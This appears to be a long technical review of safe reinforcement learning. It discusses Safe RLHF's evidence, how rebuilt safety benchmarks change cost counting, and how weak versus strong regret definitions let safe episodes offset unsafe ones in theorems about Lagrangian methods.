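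In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives a positive score to answers it classifies as harmful and a negative score to those it classifies as harmless. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that an answer is harmful, and a score of 2 means about 88%.

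Ideally, every answer would have a score of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average score instead. The average is a weaker safeguard here than in the robot tasks, because harmless answers have negative scores that can cancel out a harmful answer's positive score, while a robot's safe episodes only add zeros. For example, nine answers with a score of −5 and one with a score of 20 average −2.5.

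Their multiplier rule is a variant of gradient ascent:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J,

where J is the amount by which the recent average score exceeds the threshold and α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the rule slow when λ is small. With α = 0.1 and J = 2, a multiplier of 1 grows by 22% in one update and a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 2%. After a long safe period, the penalty could therefore take a while to recover.

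### What Safe RLHF showed

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, and applied their method three times. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training data. They also used new human labels and new reward and cost models in each round. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

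The final model was also more helpful than Alpaca. Dai and colleagues had human judges and GPT-4 compare answers in pairs, and converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. With human judges, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

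A fall from 53% to 2% is much too large to be a quirk of the judges, and two kinds of judge agreed on the direction. The evidence is weaker on three other points:

- The three models are stages of one training sequence, so they amount to one run of the full procedure. The tests show that the final model was much safer than Alpaca on these prompts, but not how often the procedure would produce such a model.
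- The judges were not fully independent of the training. The crowdworkers came from the project's own labelling operation, and Dai and colleagues wrote or selected the evaluation prompts, including a tenth of those from their own attacks.
- The multiplier is only one of several changes. New attack prompts, separate labels and repeated training could each account for part of the improvement.

The cost model adds a source of error that the robot tasks don't have, because a simulator counts steps inside a hazard exactly. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A model trained against such a score can satisfy the constraint and still give answers that people find harmful. The crowdworkers' figure of 2.45% is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the cost model.

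To isolate the effect of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive rule with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4, weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both but by less than the adaptive rule. They tested no weight between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. The robot study made a similar comparison with 25 fixed values, and the fixed multiplier beat both automatic rules in two of the 16 combinations.

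### Later work on Safe RLHF

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which includes Safe RLHF as a baseline, comes closest to testing the cost limit. Its experiments reuse the published code and most of the original settings but need a different threshold for each starting model, −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model. The Llama model already had a low average cost before safety training, so a looser threshold would have constrained it little. For Llama, the best multiplier rose sharply at a threshold of −4.5, and at −5 the constraint became impossible to meet. If the scores keep their original meaning, the Qwen threshold allows the average answer to be on the harmful side of zero. Two language models, like two robots, can therefore both "satisfy the safety constraint" at very different levels of safety.

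*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the existing methods as validated only by experiment, and proves that two new versions converge. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the threshold. This removes the multiplier's lag, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty, which adaptive multipliers were meant to avoid.

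Much of the remaining work builds on Safe RLHF without checking it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than earlier methods. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 70-million-parameter language model using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. Any systematic error in the reward and cost models would carry over to its results.

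As of late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the original three-round experiment. Dai and colleagues released the data and training code for all three rounds, so another group could retrain the model with new seeds and have different people judge the answers.

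## Test environments that were rebuilt by others

Many results in safe reinforcement learning come from one family of simulated tasks, and four teams have written new versions of them since 2017. Rewriting a task's code can change the test's strictness as much as lowering the cost limit from 25 to 10, but the change is harder to notice because the task's name and cost limit stay the same.

### From Circle and Gather to CRAX

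The first two tasks in the family, Circle and Gather, come from the 2017 CPO experiments. In Circle, an agent must run in a circle without leaving a narrow strip, and in Gather it must collect apples without touching bombs.

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym in 2019 because every paper used different tasks and scoring methods. Of the earlier tasks, they kept Circle only for debugging, outside the benchmark, and left out Gather. Their own tasks have random layouts, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route. The suite runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was proprietary at the time.

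*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) rebuilt earlier tasks in the free simulator PyBullet so that users would not need a paid MuJoCo licence. The suite brings back Circle and Gather, adapts Safety Gym's goal task under the name Reach, and adds a running task from another paper. The licensing reason had largely disappeared by the time the report came out, because DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the code.

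Ji and colleagues went back to MuJoCo for Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. Safety Gym connected to MuJoCo through mujoco-py, a library that lost support after 2021 and worked only with certain compilers, so many people struggled to install it. Ji and colleagues kept Safety Gym's three robots but adjusted the physical parameters of the point and the car because they oscillated too much. They also added two robots, made Circle a full benchmark task again, and introduced the tasks with speed limits.

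The *CRAX* team rebuilt Safety-Gymnasium tasks in 2026 to make them run faster. On the team's machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 simulated steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel copies of a task. The new suite reached about 340,000 steps per second on a humanoid task and about a million on two others. It uses MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors that doesn't yet support every type of collision. The team also deliberately made most of the inherited tasks harder. The goal task now has more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena, and the target moves at the harder levels of the pushing task. They warn that the new scores can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

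| Suite | Physics engine | How robots detect hazards | Steps per episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | MuJoCo, through mujoco-py | Simulated lidar | 1,000 | 25 in the authors' runs |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | PyBullet | Laser rays | 250 to 1,000 | 25, 10 or 0.2 |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | MuJoCo, directly | As in Safety Gym, or camera images | 1,000 in the speed tasks | 25 |
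| *CRAX* (2026) | MJX | Lidar and compass, or camera images | 200 to 2,000 | 25 |

The sensors differ more than the table shows. Safety Gym's default lidar goes through a list of objects instead of tracing rays, and calculates the direction and distance of each, with a separate reading for each kind of object. This lets a robot detect a hazard behind a pillar. A laser ray normally stops at the first solid object it hits, so a robot in Bullet-Safety-Gym may detect less of what lies ahead.

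Anyone who rebuilds a task from a description has to fill in any missing details. "Run in a wide circle but stay in a smaller safe region" doesn't give the radius, the width of the strip, the length of an episode or the starting position. Some choices are harmless. Gronauer describes Circle as a clockwise run, while Ji and colleagues give a formula that rewards running anticlockwise, but the strip is symmetrical, so the two tasks are mirror images. The choice of limit matters more. Gronauer's limit for Circle is 25, while the limits in the 2017 experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10.

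### How the counting rule changes the verdict

Suppose a robot spends 30 consecutive steps in a hazard zone in every episode, and the cost limit is 25. If each step inside the zone adds 1 to the cost, the robot's cost is 30 and it violates the limit. If only entering the zone adds 1, the cost is 1 and the robot looks extremely safe. The cost would still be 1 if the robot entered at the start of an episode and stayed for all 1,000 steps.

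A programmer could easily choose the wrong rule, because Ray and colleagues describe hazards as areas that the robot is penalised for "entering", which suggests one penalty per entry. The robot is actually penalised at every step it spends inside, but this is clear only from their description of the default cost function, which returns 1 or 0 at each step.

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation has the same ambiguity. Ji and colleagues write that a robot in Circle incurs a cost for crossing the boundary from inside to outside, but their formula assigns a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends outside. In their results, the four-legged Doggo robot trained with plain PPO had an average cost of 828.5 per episode. Crossing outwards 828 times would take more than 1,600 steps, because the robot would have to return inside between crossings. Episodes in this family of tasks normally last 1,000 steps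 or fewer, so the program must be counting steps spent outside.

*CRAX* uses a third rule for round hazards that a robot can pass through. The cost of a step is proportional to

max(0, 1 − distance from the centre / radius),

which is 0 at the edge of the hazard and highest at the centre. If the highest value is 1, the same 30 steps can have very different costs:

| Rule and path | Cost of 30 steps | Verdict at a limit of 25 |
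|---|---|---|
| 1 per step inside | 30 | Violation |
| 1 per entry | 1 | Safe |
| Cost grows with depth, robot crosses through the centre at a steady speed | about 15 | Safe |
| Cost grows with depth, robot stays in the outer tenth of the radius | at most 3 | Safe |

The depth rule may well be the most sensible of the three, since cutting a corner is usually less dangerous than driving through the middle. But passing a test that uses this rule doesn't mean a robot has passed the Safety Gym test, even though both have a limit of 25.

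Each unsafe event can also have a weight. In the *CRAX* version of Circle, each step outside the boundary adds a constant cost. The paper's tables don't give its value, but the results suggest it is about 0.1. On the hardest level, the paper shows a plain PPO robot that stays outside for a whole episode of 1,000 steps, and PPO's average cost on that level is 99.4. A limit of 25 would then allow about 250 steps outside, compared with 25 under the formula from Ji and colleagues. Someone who reads only the results table would have no reason to suspect this tenfold difference. The value of 0.1 is inferred from two published figures, and checking the code would settle it.

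Episode length also affects how strict a cost limit is. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, the limit for Circle is 25 for both the ball robot and the ant, but the ball's episodes last 250 steps and the ant's last 1,000. The ball may therefore spend 10% of its time outside the strip and the ant only 2.5%. Pushing and speed episodes in *CRAX* last 2,000 steps by default, so a limit of 25 there allows half as much cost per step, on average, as it did in Safety Gym.

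The duration of a step also varies. In *CRAX*, it is 0.008 seconds for the point robot and 0.05 seconds for the ant. At a cost of 1 per step, a limit of 25 would allow the point robot 0.2 seconds of unsafe behaviour per episode and the ant 1.25 seconds. If a rebuilt simulator used steps half as long, a robot following the same path at the same speed would have twice the cost.

### Checks against the original tasks

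Neither Gronauer nor Ji and colleagues appear to have compared their new tasks with the old ones. The *CRAX* team made the only direct comparison of this kind, on one task in which the four-legged Ant must run forwards without exceeding 2.62 metres per second. This is the easiest kind of task to match, because a standard robot model and a single speed limit define nearly all of it. The team cut their usual 2,000-step episodes to 1,000 and turned off their reward scaling. They trained their own PPO-Lagrangian on their version of the task and OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on Safety-Gymnasium's, with ten seeds and two million steps each.

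As the section on code choices described, the old and new versions both ended near a reward of 3,000 and a cost of 25, but the new version reached its highest reward after about 1.0 million steps and the old one after about 1.9 million. The team present the result as a sanity check and don't claim the two versions match step for step. They list several differences they left in place. The simulators handle contact with the ground differently, and the two PPO programs have different network sizes, optimiser settings and ways of limiting actions.

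This agreement is reassuring, but the test wasn't very demanding. A Lagrangian method steers cost towards the limit, so it should produce a cost near 25 in almost any task where the limit binds. The reward isn't very informative either. On the same Safety-Gymnasium task, seven of the eight safe algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested earned between 3,071 and 3,297. The speed limit caps how far the robot can run, so most algorithms that learn to run within it end up close to 3,000. The comparison would have exposed a serious mistake, such as a wrong speed limit or a robot that can't walk, but probably not a small one.

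The difference in learning speed is also hard to explain because the simulator and the training program changed together. Using the same training program with both simulators would separate their effects. Running one trained policy in both simulators would take less computation, and any difference in its safety cost would have to come from the task.

A more serious limitation is that safety claims rarely fail on speed tasks. In the main results from Ji and colleagues, the eight safe algorithms exceeded the limit in 4 of 48 combinations of algorithm and speed task, compared with 87 of 160 combinations of algorithm and navigation task. No one appears to have made a matched comparison for the navigation tasks, which have obstacles or boundaries.

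The same paper contains indirect evidence about navigation. OpenAI built both Safety Gym and the Safety Starter Agents. The table shows the agents' cost on four of the rebuilt tasks, as a multiple of the limit.

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 3.65 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Car, goal | 2.49 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Point, buttons | 3.01 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Point, goal | 1.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

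As in 2019, CPO far exceeded the limit and the Lagrangian methods stayed close to it or below, despite a new connection to the simulator and two modified robots. This pattern was much weaker when Ji and colleagues used their own versions of the algorithms. Their TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on three of the same four tasks, and their PPO-Lagrangian on two. Rewriting the algorithms seems to have changed the 2019 ranking more than rewriting the tasks did, although each figure comes from only a few seeds.

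### Failing to reproduce and failing to generalise

Exact copies of a test environment may not matter. Someone who wants a safe robot will use the algorithm on a machine that differs from every simulator, so a safety claim that holds in MuJoCo but fails in PyBullet, or holds for only one arrangement of hazards, is of little use to them. On this view, differences between rebuilt tasks are an advantage, because a claim that holds in several versions has passed a harder test than one that holds in an exact copy.

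This is a good argument for testing on many versions, but a failure can mean two different things. If a team runs the same algorithm on the same task with the same settings and gets a different result, the original result was lucky or depended on something unreported. This is a failure to reproduce, and it counts against the original paper. If the task is different, the original result may be correct but not apply to the new task. This failure to generalise counts against the paper only if its claims went beyond the tasks tested. CPO's theorem is such a claim because it covers any CMDP, whereas a table of results covers only the tasks in it.

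With a rebuilt task it can be difficult to tell the two apart. PPO-Lagrangian's results on the easiest hazard version of the point robot's goal task show why:

| | Safety-Gymnasium | *CRAX* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of plain PPO | 48.2 | 100.4 |
| Cost of PPO-Lagrangian | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| Share of PPO's reward that PPO-Lagrangian kept | 47% | 94% |

In Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit of 25 and lost half the reward. In the newer suite, it met the limit and lost almost no reward, even though the designers meant the task to be harder. These results don't contradict each other, because the hazards, the cost rule and the PPO implementation all differ, and the newer runs lasted 500 million steps.

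The figures for plain PPO are the most useful part of the comparison because they indicate how dangerous each task is for a robot trained only to maximise reward. To meet a cost limit of 25, a method has to remove about half of plain PPO's cost in Safety-Gymnasium and three quarters in the newer suite. If plain PPO had reached similar reward and cost in both suites, conflicting results for PPO-Lagrangian would be a reason to suspect its code or settings. But plain PPO's cost was twice as high in the newer suite, so the two suites are different tests, and the results can only show how far PPO-Lagrangian generalises.

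CPO's record on Circle is harder to interpret. It kept to the limit in 2017, but exceeded it with four of the five robots in Safety-Gymnasium. Gronauer found that CPO met the limit with all four robots in Bullet-Safety-Gym's version, at 97% to 99% of the permitted cost. It also did so with all four in Gather, and in 13 of the suite's 16 tasks overall. These results are averages over four seeds, and CPO gave up reward to meet the limit. On Circle, it earned between 33% and 72% as much reward as TRPO, which ignores cost.

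The CPO implementation in Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms library met the limit on most tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym but exceeded it on all four navigation tasks that Ji and colleagues tried with it. Because the implementation was the same, the algorithm's code doesn't explain the difference between the two suites.

Gronauer attributes CPO's safer result to a change in how the robot explores. During training, the random part of each action shrank steadily towards zero, and the final test removed it. In Safety Gym, according to Gronauer, the randomness stayed constant and CPO exceeded the safety limit. The explanation is plausible for a policy that runs close to a boundary, and it would mean that the training method, rather than the task, made CPO look safe.

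Tuning may also have helped. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for CPO on each task and reported the one with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Choosing among nine noisy results makes a pass by luck more likely, just as choosing among checkpoints does. The other constrained methods were tuned in the same way, so the comparison between them is fair, but the number of passes is probably too high for all of them. The search also used small trust regions, at most 0.001 compared with the common value of 0.01, which should make CPO's updates safer.

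Gronauer found no combination of settings that kept cost within the limit on every task, and advises against judging a new algorithm on its default settings alone. At most, then, the results show that CPO can meet its limit on Circle in a different simulator, with different robots, if someone tunes it for each robot. To find out whether the 2017 result reproduces, a team would have to run the original task with the original settings and new seeds.

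## Regret claims that let safe episodes offset unsafe ones

Theorems don't depend on lucky seeds, undocumented code or simulator quirks. Most theorems about safe learning bound regret, the total shortfall in reward or excess in cost during training. But many let episodes below the cost limit cancel out episodes above it in this total. An algorithm can then exceed the limit in half of its episodes and still have a total violation of zero.

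### Two ways to add up the excess

Suppose an algorithm trains for K episodes and uses policy π_k in episode k. Let π* be the best policy that meets the limit. Weak regret adds up signed differences over all K episodes:

- weak reward regret = Σ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k))
- weak violation = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

Strong regret replaces every negative difference with zero. Writing [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0:

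- strong reward regret = Σ [J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k)]₊
- strong violation = Σ [J_C(π_k) − d]₊

For example, the robot from the first section can reach its goal by a detour or by a shortcut through a hazard. The shortcut earns 12 more points but takes 20 more unsafe steps. If the detour has a cost of 15 per episode, the shortcut has a cost of 35. With a limit of 25, the best safe policy takes the shortcut half the time, which gives an average cost of 25 and earns an average of 6 points more than the detour. Suppose an algorithm alternates between the shortcut and the detour for 1,000 episodes.

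| | 500 shortcut episodes | 500 detour episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak violation | +5,000 | −5,000 | 0 |
| Strong violation | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Weak reward regret | −3,000 | +3,000 | 0 |
| Strong reward regret | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

By the weak measures, this algorithm is as good as one that used the best safe policy from the first episode.

Theorems usually give the rate at which regret grows with K. A sublinear bound, such as √K, grows more slowly than K, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If the bound is on weak violation, the average cost approaches the limit or falls below it, but individual policies may keep exceeding it. A bound on strong violation also limits the number of unsafe policies. As Müller and colleagues point out, if the strong violation is at most B, no more than B/ε episodes can use a policy that exceeds the limit by ε or more.

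### Why Lagrangian methods swing back and forth

The Lagrangian update from the first section would produce these alternating costs of 35 and 15 on this task if the algorithm found the best policy for the current multiplier λ in every episode. When λ is 0.55, the best policy takes the shortcut, and its cost of 35 raises λ to 0.65 (for a step size η of 0.01). When λ is 0.65, the best policy takes the detour, and its cost of 15 lowers λ back to 0.55.

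The correct multiplier λ is 0.6, where the two routes are worth the same. A smaller step size would keep λ closer to 0.6, but the cost would still jump between 35 and 15, because the best policy switches from one route to the other as λ crosses 0.6.

Methods such as PPO-Lagrangian adjust the policy gradually, so their swings are smoother, but the cost still rises above and falls below the limit because the multiplier lags.

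The update rule also shows why a proof can miss these swings. Each update adds η times the signed excess to λ, so as long as λ stays above zero,

Σ (J_C(π_k) − d) = (final λ − initial λ) / η.

A proof that λ stays within a fixed range therefore also bounds the weak violation. In the example, λ never moves by more than 0.1, so the weak violation never exceeds 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, while the strong violation grows by 10 every two episodes. Published proofs must also account for estimation errors and usually a cap on λ, but the swings don't invalidate them either.

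Such theorems do guarantee that a user who kept every policy from training and drew one at random for each new episode would get an average cost close to the limit. But if the user deployed only the last policy, it could be the one that always takes the shortcut.

### The guarantees from 2020

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) provided the first regret bounds for the main families of CMDP algorithms when the costs and transition probabilities are unknown. It analysed two algorithms that use linear programming and two Lagrangian ones. All four have bounds that grow like √K, but the bounds cover strong regret for the linear programming algorithms and only weak regret for the Lagrangian ones.

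A linear program for a CMDP has one variable for each combination of state, action and time step, which represents how often the agent takes that action in that state at that step. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these variables, so a solver can find the best safe mixture directly, without a multiplier that could overshoot. In the robot example, the solution would take the shortcut exactly half the time.

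The policy can still exceed the limit because the algorithm must estimate the costs, and its estimates are optimistic for actions it has rarely tried. Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√k after k episodes, and 1/√k summed over K episodes is about 2√K.

Linear programming becomes impractical when there are many states because the problem it has to solve is too large. Most algorithms for neural networks are Lagrangian, so the stronger guarantee covered methods that few people use on complex tasks. Efroni and colleagues left open whether an efficient Lagrangian method could have sublinear strong regret.

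### Lagrangian methods with strong guarantees

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the first partial answer, a method with strong regret of order √K. It chooses the policy that maximises

J_R(π) − [λ + η (J_C(π) − d)]₊² / (2η).

The squared term makes the penalty for an extra unsafe step rise with the policy's cost. In the robot example, with λ = 0.55 and η = 0.01, a policy that takes the shortcut 75% of the time has a cost of 30. The penalty is then 0.55 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.6, which makes the two routes equally good, so changing the policy would not improve the objective. The update then raises λ to 0.6, and the next policy takes the shortcut half the time, with a cost of exactly 25. If the algorithm had the true costs and rewards, it would stay at that policy.

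The guarantee requires the user to supply a policy that is safely below the limit, and either its margin or a lower bound on it. Müller and colleagues consider this realistic in many cases, such as a racing car that must stay on the track, where driving very slowly would be enough. The algorithm first repeats the safe policy to learn about the task. For a toy task with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a margin of 1, their formula gives about 300,000 such episodes. This estimate ignores constants and logarithms and sets the formula's free parameter to one half.

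The 2023 paper describes its method as efficient, but a year later Müller and colleagues wrote that the method was less computationally efficient than they wanted. Their 2024 method goes back to simple updates. To damp the swings, it gives the policy a bonus, weighted by τ, for keeping its choices random, and it shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update.

If the algorithm again finds the best policy for each λ, but now with the bonus at τ = 5, the robot takes the shortcut 55% of the time at λ = 0.55 and 45% at λ = 0.65. The cost then moves only between 26 and 24, instead of between 35 and 15. But the shrinking keeps λ too low, and the cost settles at 27.4, above the limit. With τ = 0.5, the cost at the balance point is only 25.3, but the policy is ten times as sensitive to λ, so a step size of 0.01 is too large and the swings return. An accurate result therefore requires a small τ,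 which requires small steps and makes learning slow.

Müller and colleagues proved a strong regret bound of order K^0.93 for this method. They assume that some policy meets the limit by some margin, but the user doesn't have to supply that policy. Although they say that the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the task, the settings in their theorem depend on this margin and on the planned number of episodes, so a user would need at least an estimate of the margin.

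They also ran a simulation to see whether cancellation happens in practice. They generated a random task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. Without that conflict, the limit would be easy to meet and nothing would oscillate. They tested each algorithm with six combinations of settings and reported the best, averaged over five runs. The older Lagrangian methods kept breaking the limit throughout training, while the new method's oscillations died down. Larger step sizes made the older methods oscillate faster, but no step size made the oscillations smaller. The older methods still scored better than the new one on weak regret.

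Müller and colleagues conclude that the older methods' strong regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They infer this from the persistent swings and acknowledge that the plotted totals might look sublinear. The inference is sound if the swings continue. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is, because it used one small task built to produce a conflict. The new method's good results also came from hand-tuned settings. With the settings from the theorem, it needed many episodes to show any benefit.

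Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, improved the rate to K^(6/7), using a similar bonus and shrinking multiplier. They reduce τ and the step size during training instead of fixing them in advance, so the user doesn't need to choose K. With high probability, the policies converge to an optimal safe policy, which makes the last policy reasonable to deploy. For simplicity, they assume that the reward and cost of each action are known, so only the transition probabilities need learning.

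Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025, first released in late 2024) reached √K with an efficient method in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their multiplier is zero if the current policy's estimated cost is within the limit, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise. L is the number of steps per episode, and ρ, which the user has to supply, is the margin by which the safest possible policy stays within the limit. The higher value is large enough that no unsafe policy can beat the best safe one after the penalty. Apart from estimation errors, every episode's penalised shortfall is then zero or positive, so no negative terms cancel the positive ones. A learning algorithm that tolerates arbitrary changes in the reward updates the policy gradually.

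A different algorithm from 2024 also has strong regret of order √K, but its computing time grows exponentially with episode length. By the formula that Müller and colleagues quote, running it for a million five-step episodes would require at least around 10^48 operations per episode.

More recently, *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* presented an algorithm with nearly constant strong violation and strong reward regret of order K^(5/6). The algorithm uses a limit below the true one, with a safety buffer that shrinks as k^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor.

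### What the rates amount to after a million episodes

Dividing each bound by K gives the average excess cost per episode. The table does this for K = 1,000,000 and ignores all constants. Every method here assumes a finite number of states and actions.

| Method | Strong violation | Average excess per episode | Extra information the method uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, Efroni and colleagues | √K | 0.001 | None about the margin |
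| Müller and colleagues (2023) | √K | 0.001 | A safe policy and its margin |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | K^0.93 | 0.38 | K and the margin |
| Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | 0.14 | Rewards and costs |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | 0.001 | K and the margin |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | Nearly constant | 0.000001 | The margin |

The difference between these rates is clearer in the number of unsafe episodes they allow. A √K bound allows at most 1,000 of the million episodes to use a policy that exceeds the limit by 1 or more, while a K^0.93 bound allows up to about 380,000.

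Each bound also contains a constant factor that depends on the size of the task, and this factor matters much more. The next table includes it for a tiny task with five states, five actions, five steps per episode, one constraint and a margin of 1. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so no episode can exceed the limit by more than 5, and a bound above 5 gives the user no information.

| Method | Size factor | Average excess allowed at K = 1,000,000 | Episodes before the bound falls below 5 |
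|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 280 | 0.28 | about 3,000 |
| Stradi and colleagues | 7,000 | 7.0 | about 2 million |
| Kitamura and colleagues | 2,200 | 310 | about 3 × 10^18 |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | 4,700 | 1,800 | about 10^42 |

(The factors for the linear programming method and the 2024 method come from a comparison by Kitamura and colleagues. For Stradi and colleagues, the five states count as 25, because their formula treats the same state at different steps as different states. All the figures leave out logarithms and numerical constants.)

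Even on a task this small, only the linear programming bound is informative after a million episodes. The result with nearly constant violation has a similar weakness, because it holds only once K is large enough. Under the formula in its proof, the safety buffer on this task doesn't shrink below 1 until about 10^27 episodes. Until then, if 1 is the largest margin that any policy can achieve, no policy can meet the tightened limit. The total violation can include all the excess from that early period and still be "nearly constant", because it doesn't grow with K afterwards.

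The bounds are even less practical for the robot in the hazard room. Its episodes last 1,000 steps, and the bound from Stradi and colleagues grows at least with the cube of the episode length, which is a billion here. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, so none of them applies to this robot, whose position is continuous.

This doesn't make the methods bad. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, and Müller and colleagues' algorithm did better in simulation than their theorem suggests. The theorems show that certain changes stop Lagrangian learning from swinging indefinitely, but they don't provide a number of violations that a user could rely on.

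### Which definition recent papers use

Both definitions are still in use, and a reader often can't tell from an abstract which one a paper has adopted. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, report a "constraint violation" bound of order √K. They define violation as

[Σ (b − J_k)]₊,

where J_k is the safety score of the policy in episode k and b is the minimum score allowed. This looks much like the strong definition, but the positive part is outside the sum, so safe episodes cancel unsafe ones before it has any effect. For the alternating robot, this violation would be zero.

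Yu and colleagues had reasons to use the weaker measure. In their setting, an adversary can change the rewards between episodes, and the number of states can be very large. Their bound is a real result for this harder setting, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm stays within its limit during training.

Claims of zero violation need the same check, because they can also let safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The 2021 paper on the Triple-Q algorithm has "zero constraint violation" in its title, but the comparison by Kitamura and colleagues lists that result under the weak measure, by which the alternating robot would also have zero violation.

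Papers that use the strong definition give it different names. Stradi and colleagues describe one of their earlier papers as bounding "strong" violation, but its title refers to "hard constraints". *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) uses "positive" violation for what appears to be the same result. The word "strict" can mean something else. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), strict feasibility involves tightening the limit by a fixed amount, and relaxed feasibility involves loosening it. The only safe way to identify the measure is to check whether the formula has the positive part inside the sum.

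Work on the strong measure continues with the 2025 and 2026 results above and *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, which appeared in October 2026.

### Regret as a measured cost rate

In experiments with neural networks, "regret" is usually a measured quantity. Ray and colleagues measure a run's "safety regret" by its cost rate, the average cost per step of training. Unlike the regret in the theorems, the cost rate is calculated from the costs that occurred, and it does not show how they would grow in a longer run.

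The cost rate is nevertheless closely related to weak violation. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, then apart from chance,

weak violation = K × (1,000 × cost rate − d).

The alternating robot has a cost rate of 0.025, which gives K × (25 − 25) = 0. A robot with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode has the same rate.

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "potentially controversial". They argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. They say the rate is also easier to interpret than a total and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They count all costs, not only those above the limit, because equal amounts of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. They measure cost throughout training because separate test episodes would leave out the harm done while learning.

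Their results show that this can matter for a comparison. In the 2019 test, TRPO-Lagrangian finished training with a slightly smaller violation than PPO-Lagrangian but had a slightly higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245, where plain PPO's is 1). It also earned more reward, so under Ray and colleagues' rule for comparing algorithms, neither method is better overall. With three seeds per task, both safety differences could be due to chance. CPO's cost rate was 0.646, so its problems weren't confined to the end of training.

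Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate hides swings between safe and unsafe episodes. They also warn that a much longer run can dilute harm from early in training. Suppose a robot has a cost of 100 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 20 in every later one. After 10,000 episodes its average cost is 28, above the limit of 25. After 20,000 episodes the average is 24, even though the early episodes are the same.

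Strong violation would reveal both problems, but it is harder to measure. Researchers have to estimate a policy's expected cost from a batch of episodes. Estimation noise accumulates when only positive errors count, whereas in the cost rate positive and negative errors largely cancel. With 30 episodes per batch and a standard deviation of 50 between episodes, a policy exactly at the limit would appear to exceed it by about 3.6 per episode on average.

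### When offsetting is the right thing to do

Weak violation is the correct measure when harm depends only on the total. Stradi and colleagues mention advertising auctions, in which an automated bidder must not exhaust its budget. If the budget allows an average of $25 a day, spending $35 one day and $15 the next does no harm, so the first day should not count as a violation.

The same can be true of physical harm. Suppose each step in a hazard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a part, which someone then replaces. Over 1,000 episodes, the alternating robot and a robot with a steady cost of 25 both take 25,000 unsafe steps, so each breaks about 25 parts. Their expected damage is the same, even though the alternating robot has a strong violation of 5,000 and the steady robot has a strong violation of zero.

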